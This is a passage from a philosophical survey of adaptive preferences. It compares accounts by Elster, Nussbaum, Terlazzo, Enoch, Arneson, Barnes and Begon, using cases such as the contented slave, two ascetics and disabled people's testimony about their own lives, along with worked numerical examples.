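Weimer therefore outlines two mixed theories. On both, a preference is adaptive, in the suspect sense, only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and isn't autonomous. Both also tie autonomy to deliberation about whether to have the preference at all. A brainwashed person may be able to contemplate her preference with satisfaction and think cleverly about how to act on it, but she can't seriously consider having a different one. For that she needs alternatives that she knows about and can imagine adopting. The deliberation doesn't have to end in a conscious choice, since someone who has weighed several options may gradually come to prefer one.

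One of the theories, like Terlazzo's, requires the alternatives to be actually valuable. The other requires only that the person herself found some alternative worth considering. Weimer expects the first theory to agree with Khader's definition about most cases, because conditions that support flourishing usually give people worthwhile options to think about.

For example, suppose a girl grows up knowing three possible futures. She could serve a husband, serve a brother's household, or become a servant in the city. She thinks seriously about all three and chooses marriage, on terms that leave her short of food. If autonomy requires valuable alternatives, her preference isn't autonomous, and the mixed theory that requires them can call it adaptive. If she only needs to have found the alternatives worth considering, her preference is autonomous and outsiders should not interfere with it.

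Weimer says that the theory requiring valuable alternatives is the better political tool, while the other is more respectful of agency. He thinks respect should take priority, so he favours the theory that leaves the girl's preference alone. He accepts a similar result for a clinically depressed man who would rather not seek help. If the man had alternatives he thought deserved serious reflection, his preference shouldn't be subject to public scrutiny, even if other people see no value in it or in the alternatives.

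This seems too generous to oppressive societies, which often leave people a few options. But the problem is less serious than it appears, because a government can criticize the girl's options without criticizing her preference. On Nussbaum's view, she is entitled to an education and enough food however her autonomy is judged. The depressed man is a harder case for Weimer, because depression can affect which alternatives seem worth thinking about. His sense of what deserves reflection therefore may not reliably show whether he is deciding for himself.

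### Both defects or either one

Weimer's theories discount a preference only if both the way the person formed it and its content are defective. One could instead discount a preference if either is defective. The table compares these rules using cases from earlier in the debate. In the table, a preference counts as soundly formed if the person had decent alternatives and nobody bullied or deceived her into it.

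| | Content is compatible with flourishing | Content conflicts with flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound formation** | A woman with several good options prefers a life in which she eats well. Neither rule discounts this. | A monk who could have lived many other ways prefers to fast until his health suffers. Only the "either" rule discounts this. |
| **Unsound formation** | A host from a bullying family prefers to give away a favourite ornament. Only the "either" rule discounts this. | The undereating woman prefers to go hungry. Both rules discount this. |

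A purely procedural definition discounts every preference with an unsound history (the bottom row), and a purely substantive one discounts every preference that conflicts with the person's flourishing (the right-hand column). The "both" rule is narrower because it discounts only preferences with both defects, and the "either" rule is wider because it discounts preferences with at least one. Suppose that 1,000 people each have one preference at issue. Of these preferences, 300 have an unsound history, 200 conflict with the person's flourishing, and 120 have both defects. The "both" rule then discounts 120 preferences, and the "either" rule discounts 300 + 200 − 120 = 380.

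Officials' mistakes also affect the two rules differently. Suppose officials check for each defect separately, notice it 80% of the time when it is present, and wrongly report it 10% of the time when it is absent. If their mistakes are independent, the "both" rule catches 64% of the people who have both defects and wrongly flags 1% of those who have neither. The "either" rule catches 96% and wrongly flags 19%. In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent. An official who is shocked by how little a woman eats may be quick to decide that her upbringing was oppressive, and then the "both" rule protects her less than these figures suggest.

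Which mistakes matter more depends on what the definition is for. In *Adaptive Preferences* (2015), Terlazzo divides existing accounts into two groups. Some philosophers want to know how adaptive preferences affect well-being, and they develop detailed theories. Others want a tool for reducing oppression, and their accounts tend to be less developed and easier to criticize. She proposes to strengthen these political accounts with elements from the well-being accounts, and then uses the political project to show where the well-being accounts fall short. Begon instead separates the two purposes by distinguishing two kinds of adaptive preference.

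The case of the host with the ornament shows why a complete merger would be difficult. A friend who cares about the host's well-being has reason to wonder whether giving the ornament away is good for someone who learned to want nothing. A government trying to reduce oppression doesn't need that information. It might want to know about the monk because he is ill, but there is no injustice in his history for it to correct.

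An institution can also use different rules at different stages. A health service could use the "either" rule to decide whom to approach, since a mistake at that stage leads only to an unnecessary conversation. It could then require both defects, and some further reason to interfere, before acting against anyone's stated wishes. Under these rules, a nurse would visit the monk, but he could ask her to leave.

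## Counteradaptive preferences and expensive tastes

Most examples in this debate are of people who want little because they can get little. But being unable to get something can also make a person want it more. Elster calls this counteradaptive preference formation, the opposite of sour grapes. He imagines someone who prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris once he has moved to London.

A preference is counteradaptive only if the person wants something because it is unavailable. Vasanti had no way to make her husband stop beating her, but that wasn't why she wanted him to stop. A better sign than unavailability is that the preference would fade if the person could easily satisfy it.

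Elster thinks nobody could choose to have such preferences, so he puts them down to a "perverse drive". That seems too strong. He admits in a footnote that a target that keeps moving can give people an incentive, and an ambitious person might want to stay dissatisfied for that reason. But the drive can also be ruinous. Elster adapts an example from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a man with two goods accepts any trade that gives him more of whichever he has less of:

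| | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| After one trade | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After two trades | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| After three trades | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Each trade looks like an improvement to him because he overvalues what he lacks, but after three trades he has less of both goods. Elster adds that a very conservative person who started at the bottom of the table might refuse every trade back up, because he overvalues what he has and each trade would mean giving up some of the good he has most of. Elster considers this conservatism akin to adaptive preference.

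### The symmetry argument

If responding to availability is what makes adaptive preferences defective, counteradaptive preferences should be just as suspect:

1. The fox's preference is defective because he has it only on account of the grapes being out of reach, which has no bearing on how good they are.
2. Someone with a counteradaptive preference wants a thing only on account of its being out of reach, which has no bearing on how good it is either.
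3. So if the fox's preference is defective, the counteradaptive preference is too.

Elster seems committed to this result. The man who moves between Paris and London reverses a strict preference whenever his options change, so he fails Elster's test for autonomous preferences. Elster does think counteradaptive preferences are less troublesome for ethics. Someone who loses a perverse drive becomes more autonomous and more satisfied, whereas someone who stops adapting may become more autonomous but more frustrated. But this shows only that counteradaptive preferences force fewer hard choices on a utilitarian, not that they are less defective.

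The argument also limits what one can learn from people's unfulfilled wants. Elster says that if someone wants many things she isn't free to do, this is some evidence that necessity hasn't shaped her wants. It is evidence that she hasn't resigned herself, but she may still want those things only because she can't have them.

The result of Colburn's test depends on what the person could know about himself. If the man in Paris believes that London has better theatre, and would stop believing it once he noticed that he always admires the city he isn't in, the influence on him is covert and his preference fails. A teenager who cheerfully says that she wants to read a book because her school banned it knows why she wants it, so her preference passes. She would probably also pass Bruckner's test, since she approves of wanting what the school forbids. Both philosophers can accept equal treatment,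 as the symmetry argument requires, because they apply the same test whether a preference has shifted toward what is available or away from it. But they reject the assumption that responding to availability is always a defect.

A defender of a substantive definition has no reason to treat counteradaptive and adaptive preferences equally. Suppose the authorities close the girls' school in a town, and a girl who used to find lessons dull now longs to go back. Education is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, so her wish counts, however she came by it. If another girl reacts to the closure by deciding that school is pointless, her preference doesn't count.

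The closure wrongs the girl who longs for school, and she may want school partly because she recognizes the wrong. If so, her preference is sensitive to the injustice *as* an injustice, and so meets Enoch's criterion for an autonomy deficit. But it would be perverse to tell her that her wish to go to school isn't fully her own because the authorities had no right to stop her. The case is another reason for Enoch to restrict his criterion to people who stop wanting what injustice denied them.

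One reason to discount the girl's wish is that it may be a poor prediction of how much she will enjoy school. Elster asks whether giving someone access to a forbidden thing is a gain at all if he then loses his taste for it, and points out that a utilitarian who relies only on rankings cannot answer. For schooling, the question matters less than it seems to, because the girl was entitled to an education even when it bored her. The authorities should reopen the school whether or not her longing would survive the first week of lessons. If they instead dismissed her longing as perverse and waited for it to pass, she might well stop wanting to go. They could call this a release from a counteradaptive preference, but to anyone else it would look like sour grapes.

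### Expensive tastes

An expensive taste is a preference that takes more resources than usual to satisfy to an ordinary level, and it need not be for anything forbidden. Philosophers have discussed such tastes mainly as a problem for equality of welfare, the view that justice requires making people equally happy or satisfying their preferences equally.

Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equality of welfare implies that the second person should have a larger income. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed this objection to equality of welfare at length. If someone deliberately cultivates a taste for fine wine, equality of welfare requires others to make do with less so that he can be as satisfied as they are. Dworkin concluded that egalitarians should instead equalize resources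 and let people bear the cost of their own tastes.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that the objection defeats equality of welfare but thinks Dworkin draws the wrong conclusion from it. Cohen thinks compensation should depend on whether people can be held responsible for needing more. A man who buys his food at Fortnum's, a luxury grocer in London, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market has no claim to compensation. But some people feel the cold badly and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as their neighbours. In Dworkin's terms they have an expensive taste too, and his theory gives them nothing extra. Cohen would compensate them because they didn't choose to feel the cold and can't do anything about it. He admits that it is often unclear who is at fault, as with grumpy people who would need a lot of money to cheer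 up.

Cohen also denies that satisfaction is the only thing egalitarians care about. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is happy by any standard, yet egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair. Cohen therefore wants people to have equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare and also things like being able to get around. On this view, someone who has adapted to poverty and is satisfied with very little may still have a claim to more.

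In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) keeps preference satisfaction as the measure but equalizes people's chances of achieving it. Roughly, each person should enter adult life facing options with equally good prospects. If two people start out equal and one then voluntarily cultivates an expensive preference, she has no claim to extra resources.

Arneson distinguishes two claims people might make when they say that we are responsible for our preferences. The stronger claim is that we controlled everything that formed them, which he says is always false. The weaker claim is that we could change them now, with some effort or sacrifice. He thinks the weaker claim is compatible with compensating people for hard-to-satisfy preferences, at least until they could catch up with everyone else by adapting.

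So a theory of justice may expect the wine lover to adapt in the way Nussbaum regrets in Jayamma, the brick worker who didn't waste time wishing for better pay. Arneson does recognize a limit, saying it would be wildly implausible to hold someone who can't use his legs responsible for developing aims that this wouldn't hinder. But the wine lover and the man who can't walk might find it equally hard to change what they want. Saying that walking matters more than wine helps explain why only the wine lover should have to adapt, but that is a judgement about the content of their preferences.

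People can fully endorse a preference and still reasonably disagree about who should pay for it. Arneson imagines two poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other uses a cactus drink. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy while wholeheartedly affirming its religion.

### Growing up with plenty

Suppose Hugh grew up in a house with a cook and a driver. He has never imagined living any other way, and plain food and crowded buses make him miserable. He didn't cultivate these tastes, just as Jayamma didn't decide to expect low pay. Both came to want roughly what their surroundings offered, without comparing it with much else.

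There is some evidence that wants rise with opportunities as well as falling with deprivation. Elster discusses a 1949 study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in branches where promotion was more likely. One explanation is that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that soldiers with poor prospects had stopped wanting promotion, while better prospects let the others keep wanting it. On either explanation, the soldiers' satisfaction is a bad guide to how good their opportunities were.

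Hugh's preferences pass most tests of content. Eating well and travelling comfortably don't conflict with basic flourishing, and he doesn't want to go without anything on Nussbaum's list. They would fail if he also wanted his cook to have no right to leave. Rawls held that pleasure in subjecting others to a lesser liberty should have no weight in deciding what is just, and Cohen agrees. But many of the preferences people acquire from privilege are merely expensive and involve no wish to dominate anyone.

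Elster could say that Hugh hasn't adapted, since no frustration drove him to change his mind. But the same is true of anyone who has been poor from birth and never hoped for more. If lifelong habit makes that person's preference suspect, it should make Hugh's suspect too. Zupancic proposes extending the concept of adaptive preference to everyone, including privileged people, partly to make the behaviour of oppressed people easier to understand. This avoids treating the habits of the rich as the norm, but it leaves open which habits to discount.

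### Ten units and fifty

In a hypothetical case, Mina grew up poor and Hugh grew up rich. She reaches a satisfaction score of 60 with 10 units of resources, while he needs 50, so each unit adds 6 points to her score and 1.2 to his. These rates stay constant, the two of them have 60 units between them, and a person needs 25 units to have the central capabilities.

Equal satisfaction leaves the current distribution unchanged. If 12 more units became available, Mina would get 2 and Hugh would get 10, which would raise both scores to 72. Under this principle, Hugh's upbringing entitles him to five-sixths of any additional units.

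A capability threshold guarantees each of them 25 units. Mina gains 15, although she hasn't asked for them, and Hugh has to give up some of his. The threshold doesn't determine who gets the remaining 10 units. If Hugh keeps them all, he has 35 units and his score falls to 42. On this view, the lower score isn't an objection, because he still has every capability on the list.

An endorsement test determines only which preferences count, so it needs a distributive rule, such as equal satisfaction, to go with it. If Mina and Hugh both endorse their tastes, Mina again gets 10 units and Hugh gets 50. Suppose instead that Mina reflects and repudiates her low expectations, and that she would need 30 units to score 60 on the wants she does endorse. Each unit then gives her 2 points. If Hugh still endorses his tastes, equal satisfaction requires 22.5 units for Mina and 37.5 for Hugh, which gives each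 of them 45 points.

| | Mina | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 10 | 50 |
| Capability threshold | at least 25 | at least 25 |
| Endorsement test, both approve | 10 | 50 |
| Endorsement test, only Mina repudiates | 22.5 | 37.5 |

With these numbers, Mina stays below the threshold even after rejecting the preferences she formed in response to poverty, because Hugh's tastes still count in full.

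Arneson's theory might not help Mina much either. He measures people's prospects by what they would prefer after careful deliberation with full information, then adjusts for how stubborn their actual preferences are, what it would cost to educate them out of those preferences, and how likely anyone is to try. His example is someone with a fixed taste for cheap thrills, who gets more from a bottle of jug wine than from a volume of Shelley. The adjustment can bring back effects of Mina's poverty that the deliberation might have removed. If her modest wants are just as fixed, and nobody will pay for her education, she counts as cheap to satisfy partly because everyone has neglected her. Arneson also requires that people be equally aware of their options and equally able to choose among them, unless they are to blame for the difference. That would help Mina if she doesn't know what she is missing,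 but not if she knows and no longer cares.

Cohen has the opposite problem with Hugh. Nobody chooses his parents, so Hugh's misery on the bus looks like bad luck, and Cohen thinks people should be compensated for bad luck. Cohen can reply that Hugh is owed compensation only for a disadvantage he can't now rectify. If Hugh could learn to like plain food within a year, he has at most a claim to some help during that year.

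### Discounting only the preferences of the deprived

A definition can justify discounting Mina's preferences but not Hugh's only if it identifies a defect that hers have and his lack. If the defect is that the available options shaped a preference without the person thinking about it, Hugh's preferences have it too. Someone who applies this standard only to poor people is relying on another standard without admitting it.

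Enoch's criterion does treat Mina and Hugh differently if her poverty was unjust and nobody violated his rights. But that hardly makes Hugh more the author of his tastes, since he has given them no more thought than she has hers.

Substantive definitions do better, because they don't single out the deprived as such. A rich man who prefers to starve himself has a preference that conflicts with flourishing, and so would Mina if she had the same preference. Such preferences may be more common where people have less. Khader also requires that the preference formed in bad conditions, which excludes the rich man. This requirement makes sense for a development agency looking for people who need its help, but not for deciding whose judgement to trust.

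The purpose matters because discounting a preference can either help or harm the person who has it. If officials refuse to treat Mina's contentment as proof that 10 units are enough, she gets more. They can also refuse to treat Hugh's discontent as proof that he needs 50, because satisfaction is a poor measure of what either of them is owed. But suppose the council asks residents how to spend its budget, and Mina asks for a water pump while Hugh asks for a better road to the airport. If the council sets her request aside because poverty shaped it, but accepts his as stated, Hugh gets his road and Mina loses both the pump and her say in the decision.

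## The contented slave, the voluntary ascetic and adaptation to disability

Mina would probably take more resources if the council offered them, but some people wouldn't. A slave may say he would rather stay with his master, a nun may turn down a good dinner, and a blind woman may turn down a cure. Each prefers something most people would try to avoid, but few people would want to treat the three preferences alike.

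### The contented slave

Philosophers have long used the contented slave to argue against the view that freedom or welfare consists in getting what one wants. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom were only the absence of obstacles to one's desires, a slave could become free by giving up every desire he can't satisfy.

Suppose Davus is born into slavery in a Roman household. He keeps the accounts, eats fairly well, and says he would rather stay than be free.

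A contented slave might still prefer freedom to slavery. If he would leave as soon as someone opened the gate, his preference hasn't adapted in Enoch's sense. Or he might like the work but not being owned. Suppose a neighbour offers him the same desk, meals and company, plus wages and the right to leave. If he would take that job, he wanted the life of the household, and slavery was the only way he could have it. Philosophers worry about the slave who would turn the job down because he thinks he was born to serve.

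Suppose Davus does think that. Frankfurt and Bruckner have grounds to discount his wish to stay if he is ashamed of it, but not if he is proud of it, even if nothing else in his life is different. Christman also doesn't discount the wish if Davus can think about his upbringing without feeling alienated from what it made him want. Davus's pride makes no difference to Enoch, who doesn't treat alienation as a feeling. An unjust institution shaped the wish, and probably his pride in it too. Nussbaum and Terlazzo don't ask how he feels about the wish either.

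New information affects a different group of verdicts. Suppose Davus's master has told him that freed slaves starve, which is false. The lie can explain his preference only while he doesn't know it is a lie, so Colburn would call the influence covert. If Davus learns the truth and wants to leave at once, Baber would say he preferred freedom all along. But he might still want to stay, even after also learning that the household raised him to feel born to serve because that was convenient. Then nothing hidden explains his preference. If freed slaves really do starve, staying is his best option, and his preference for it is little evidence of how he would rank slavery against a freedom in which he could support himself.

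For Elster, it matters how Davus became content. Davus had never known or wanted freedom, so he had no frustration to relieve, and his preference isn't adaptive in Elster's narrow sense. The definition does cover a man whom slavers captured at thirty and who longed for home until the longing faded without his noticing, because he resembles Elster's fox almost exactly. Elster doesn't claim that Davus is autonomous, but his definition gives no reason to doubt it.

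Now suppose the master dies and frees Davus in his will. Davus spends ten years with wages, a house and the right to go where he likes, and then says he was better off before. This changes more of the verdicts than any other part of the story. Davus has had a live and valuable alternative, so Terlazzo would stop calling his preference adaptive if he reconsidered it and kept it. Khader would have little reason left to think Davus might give it up. Enoch would want to know whether Davus's reasons for preferring his old life come from anything besides his upbringing. Nussbaum would still give the preference no weight in deciding what a society should guarantee, because it is a preference to go without things on her list.

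No one may buy him back under any of these verdicts. Even Mill, who thought Mormon marriages should be tolerated, opposed enforcing a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be giving up all his later choices. Enoch adds that when oppressed people consent to their oppression, their consent sometimes indicates how deep the oppression goes. The contented slave is therefore a good objection to judging institutions by how satisfied their victims are. He is a weaker objection to using reflective endorsement as a test of autonomy, because someone could hold both that Davus's preference is fully his own and that his master should have freed him years ago.

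### Two ascetics in one convent

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* compares someone who enters a religious order with a woman in a patriarchal society who wants equally few comforts. Begon finds only the second preference suspect. She stipulates that the person in the order had other options, was better informed, and faced no outside pressure. Because these two cases differ in several ways, it helps to compare cases that differ in only one.

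Clare grew up in a rich merchant's house. Agnes grew up without enough to eat, and she longed for more until the longing faded without her noticing. At thirty they enter the same convent, where both sleep on boards and fast until their health suffers. Both say that God asks this of them, and either could leave at any time.

A definition that considers only harm to basic flourishing discounts both Agnes's and Clare's preferences, while one that requires only reflective endorsement counts both. Terlazzo's test discounts only Agnes's, because Clare had good alternatives when she formed her preference and Agnes did not. Khader's definition also distinguishes the two cases, as does Enoch's if Agnes's poverty was unjust.

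Neither woman necessarily disagrees with Nussbaum about what is good. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes a celibate monk, who sees the value of sexual satisfaction and gives it up, from an asexual person who thinks a life without that opportunity can be a flourishing one. Most ascetics are like the monk, since giving up food would be little sacrifice if food weren't worth having. Terlazzo suggests that on Nussbaum's early view, adaptive preferences might be those that reflect a failure to recognize the value of the goods on her list. Even that broad definition would not count most ascetics' preferences as adaptive.

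Agnes's past less clearly counts against her. Each chose between the life she knew, which was one of hunger for Agnes and comfort for Clare, and one she had only heard of. If not having tried both lives makes a preference suspect, Clare's was suspect when she arrived, though perhaps not after her first winter.

Begon can defend her narrower claim that people need some experience of a central capability before their rejection of it can count as evidence about what everyone is entitled to. Agnes may live as she likes, but if she says that nobody needs more food than she had as a girl, a government shouldn't cut rations on her word. If Clare says the same, the government should listen to her, though it needn't agree.

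Now suppose instead that Agnes's longing faded because, at fifteen, she saw that she would never have enough and trained herself to want less. The Stoics recommended something similar. Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that people should wish for things to happen as they do happen. Elster would call this character planning and would not see it as a threat to her autonomy.

People are usually held responsible for preferences they cultivated in themselves, but usually not for those that others gave them through hypnosis or conditioning. David Zimmerman argues that this contrast is too simple, because self-abnegation under oppression can compromise a person's autonomy even though she brings it about herself. His question of how such self-abnegation differs from character planning remains.

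One might compare why each woman tries to want less. Clare does so because she thinks wealth distracts her from God, and she would keep trying however much she had. Agnes did so to make going without stop hurting, and she would have stopped trying if she had had enough to eat. But wanting the pain to stop is a value of Agnes's own, and a sensible one. Her only choices were to be hungry and mind it or to be hungry and not mind, which places the defect in her circumstances, where Terlazzo looks for it.

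A Stoic would answer that Agnes lost nothing, because food and comfort were never real goods. If that is true, she learned it at fifteen, and if not, she talked herself out of wanting something worth having. Either way, because her method was the same as Clare's, the difference between self-abnegation and character planning seems to depend on a judgement about her options or about what she gave up.

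Obedience raises a different problem from poverty. Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* describes self-abnegation as losing touch with one's own agency. A self-abnegating person can still give reasons for what she does, but the reasons are someone else's. Wieland thinks this happens regularly in hierarchical institutions and can be voluntary. On this account, a nun who wants almost nothing may be fully in touch with her agency, but a nun who can only repeat what the abbess says is not, even if she is well fed. Enoch allows that someone might choose a much less autonomous life and be fully responsible for that choice. A nun's decision to join a convent could then be her own even if few of her later decisions are.

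### Barnes on the testimony of disabled people

Nearly everyone agrees that slavery is bad for slaves and that hunger is bad for the hungry, but people disagree about whether disability is bad for disabled people. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability makes someone different but doesn't by itself make them worse off.

Barnes grants that disability makes life harder. Her argument depends on distinguishing local quality of life, meaning how things go in one area, from overall quality of life. A feature can make some areas worse and others better, and leave a person better off on the whole. She compares disability to being gay. Gay people face stigma and can't have a biological child with their partner, but many value being gay and think their lives are better for it.

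Some disabled people describe their lives in the same way. Barnes quotes Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was gradually going blind and didn't feel inclined to take a cure if one came. Atkinson found that her other senses grew as her sight faded, and concluded that a blind life is different but "not lesser". Barnes also accepts that others find their disability devastating. She infers that having a disability doesn't determine how well someone's life goes.

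Her view is compatible with thinking that disability should sometimes be prevented. She argues that a parent who refuses to vaccinate a child against polio does wrong, because parents have a duty to protect their children from serious local harms, even ones that later benefits might outweigh.

Critics can say that people like Atkinson are telling themselves what they need to believe. Barnes agrees that disabled people can be wrong about their own lives, but she thinks their testimony is much better evidence than the alternative, which is mostly what non-disabled people imagine disability is like. She also distrusts the habit of explaining away testimony to protect a belief that seems obvious. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes her as observing that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being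 straight.

A more careful critic might call the testimony an adaptive preference. Barnes replies that this risks assuming the conclusion:

1. An adaptive preference, in the suspect sense, is one that has changed to accommodate something bad.
2. So a blind woman's preference for her life is adaptive in this sense only if blindness is bad.
3. Whether blindness is bad is the question her testimony was supposed to help answer.

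The argument works only if the definition of adaptive preference mentions badness, and Elster's doesn't. Using Elster's definition, a critic could ask whether the blind woman's view formed without her awareness, and he need not assume anything about blindness. But he would need evidence about how her view formed, and he would have to ask the same question about a sighted woman's preference for seeing, which she has probably examined less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) similarly says that the criteria for adaptive preferences, whatever they are, should apply to disability just as they apply to moving abroad, marrying or having a child.

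Content-based definitions are more vulnerable to circular reasoning. Nussbaum's earlier lists included the exercise of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. If she had dismissed a blind person's testimony because it conflicted with the list, she would have been reasoning in a circle. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* finds the same risk in Nussbaum's method generally. People with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it.

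A defender of a content-based definition can avoid circularity by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed item. Connie Panzarino, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, was mostly paralysed and couldn't swallow solid food. She ran a psychotherapy practice, sat on several boards, travelled, made art and had a lover. She might have exaggerated how much she enjoyed this life, but she led it whether or not her preferences had adapted. Her life shows that work, love and play don't require ordinary mobility, and we can conclude this without first deciding how good it is to walk. Since about 2000 Nussbaum has worded her list more generally, so that it includes being able to use the senses without requiring any particular one.

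### Wrongs and impairments

Barnes also offers a positive reason to treat disability differently from abuse. In the standard cases of adaptive preference, one person or group exploits another, which is a good reason to doubt what the victims say. Disability isn't something one group does to another. In her companion article, *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), she calls it an intrinsic feature of a person, like sex or sexuality.

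Begon thinks this distinction is misleading, because people can lack a central capability for either kind of reason. An employer who won't hire deaf people takes away the opportunity for meaningful work. Severe chronic pain also takes away opportunities, even if nobody is at fault.

The two kinds of cause can also combine. Suppose one woman loses her sight through illness and another because a man attacks her. Ten years later, both would refuse a cure, for the same stated reasons. It would be odd to say that only the first woman's preference is fully her own. Enoch's original criterion probably avoids this result, since the wrongness of the attack seems incidental to the second woman's preference, as the wrongness of the kidnapping was to the pianist's love of music. But the narrower condition that helped Enoch with the gay activist is less helpful here, because the second woman has stopped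 wanting what the attacker took from her. Enoch could answer that she has made the preference her own by thinking it over. That will often be true, but it means the narrower condition isn't enough by itself to sort cases.

Barnes proposed another test in a 2016 book. As Begon describes it in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, a preference is unreliable if it clearly doesn't fit the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. A battered woman who says she wants to stay but dreads her husband coming home would fail this test, and many contented disabled people would pass. Begon objects that women who have absorbed milder kinds of sexism may feel no such conflict. People also feel anxious about things they are right to want, such as a demanding job. The test is more useful for protecting people from being wrongly judged to have adaptive preferences than for finding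 oppression.

### What a preference formed under exclusion can show

Begon's alternative relies on her category of justice-adaptive preferences, which are a poor guide to entitlements. A preference is justice-adaptive if the person formed it without the central capabilities. For their preferences to be a reliable guide, people must have had the chance to use those capabilities, but they needn't value them. This avoids the circularity Begon found in Nussbaum, because someone who has had an opportunity and rejects it is still a reliable judge of entitlements.

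She then divides impairments into two groups. Deafness, blindness and short stature take away some opportunities, such as hearing music, but none that a dignified life requires. People with these impairments are disabled mostly by exclusion from schools, jobs and politics. A deaf person whom society has not excluded has the central capabilities, so her preference for a deaf life is as good a guide to justice as anyone's preferences. The second group includes chronic pain and severe paralysis, which remove central capabilities however society treats people.

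Begon gives the example of a disabled person who decides against university because the universities are unwelcoming and badly adapted. The decision may be entirely rational, and it is good evidence of what is best for this person as things stand, but it is not evidence that the universities have treated disabled people fairly. If the same person would go to an accessible university, that counterfactual preference is reliable evidence about both the person's interests and the universities' fairness.

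Someone else might have absorbed the idea that university isn't for people like them, and might not even want universities to change. If this belief fits everything else they think, Begon still treats them as an authority on what is good for them, given the preferences they now have. But she denies that the preference is fully autonomous or shows what anyone is owed. She blames the circumstances, and she thinks almost everyone has some preferences that are a poor guide to their own interests, so neither diagnosis singles out disabled people as bad reasoners.

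Her view implies that if a society removed every disadvantage it attaches to deafness, a deaf person who wanted to hear would have no claim in justice to a cure. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* admits that this may seem callous, and compares this person to the many people who would like to be better looking but aren't entitled to it. In practice the question may seldom come up, because no society is close to removing those disadvantages, and Begon allows that a cure might be the practical way to compensate people for them.

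Begon's treatment of severe impairments is harder to accept. Suppose a completely paralysed man says that mobility isn't essential to a good life. Begon doesn't call him irrational or deny that his life is good, but she wouldn't let his opinion remove mobility from the list of things everyone is owed, because his experience is so far from the norm. That seems right as a way to protect other people's wheelchairs and ramps. But her rule demands experience only from those who reject an opportunity. Someone who has never been paralysed can insist that mobility is essential without having tried life without it, much as Clare could praise hunger before she had felt it. If people who have mobility tend to overrate it, Begon's procedure won't correct them. She reduces this risk by describing capabilities broadly, so that a wheelchair counts as a way of having mobility.

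### Being satisfied and not wanting a cure

Philosophers often cite the "disability paradox", which is that disabled people report much better lives than non-disabled people expect. Begon takes the label from a 1999 article by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger. She reads the growing body of evidence as showing that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than others do, and sometimes higher.

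Hiller's *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, a review of the empirical literature, concludes that the claim that people who become disabled typically have little or no permanent loss of enjoyment is probably untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hiller's finding that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities. Hiller also thinks that discrimination doesn't explain the whole difference. But the review strongly supports the view that most disabled people have good lives. Barnes's critics can't use it to dismiss people like Atkinson, because an average is weak evidence about any one person.

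Averages can also hide very different risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two operations that save a patient's life. One always leaves the patient with moderately restricted movement. The other does no harm in 98% of cases but causes total paralysis and severe chronic pain in 2%. The average loss of well-being could be about the same for both, and patients could still reasonably disagree about which to have.

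Self-ratings measure satisfaction, which can recover without any change in what someone prefers. Enoch's colostomy patients, for example, would still rather be without the colostomy. Atkinson, by contrast, isn't sure she wants to see again. A survey of satisfaction alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would also need to ask people whether they would take a safe cure, and whether they would rather never have had the condition.

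The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing interest in transition costs. Losing an ability disrupts a person's life, and gaining one can too. A man who has been blind for forty years might wish he had been born sighted but still refuse surgery, because he would have to learn to see and reorganize his life. His refusal doesn't show that he prefers blindness to sight. Similarly, people who dread going blind may mostly dread the first two years of adjusting to it.

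A newly disabled person may regain satisfaction by learning new skills, taking up different goals, comparing herself with different people, or getting used to her circumstances. Some of these changes should worry an observer more than others. New skills improve a life on almost any theory of well-being. New goals improve it on a desire theory if they are easier to achieve, but they may add little on an objective-list theory. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated adaptation too much like the dulling of a sensation. Judgement, coping strategies and the person's surroundings also matter.

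Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, argues that the preferences of adapted patients are not irrational on any of the main accounts of adaptive preference, and that health policy therefore shouldn't discount them. Stramondo, in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, similarly argues that neither autonomy-based nor well-being-based definitions of adaptive preferences support a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's assessments of their own lives.

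The effect of these ratings depends on the decision a health service uses them to make. Suppose a year in full health scores 100, the public guesses that a year with a colostomy scores 60, and patients rate it at 85. If the service is deciding whether to save the life of someone with a colostomy who would live ten more years, saving them is worth 8.5 healthy years by the patients' rating and 6 by the public's. If it is deciding whether to fund an operation that reverses colostomies, ten years of benefit are worth 1.5 healthy years by the patients' rating and 4 by the public's. The patients' higher rating therefore strengthens the case for saving their lives but weakens the case for funding their operation, although they may want it very much. The service could avoid some of this problem by asking patients directly how much they want the operation, instead of inferring this from how satisfied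 they are.

### The verdicts compared

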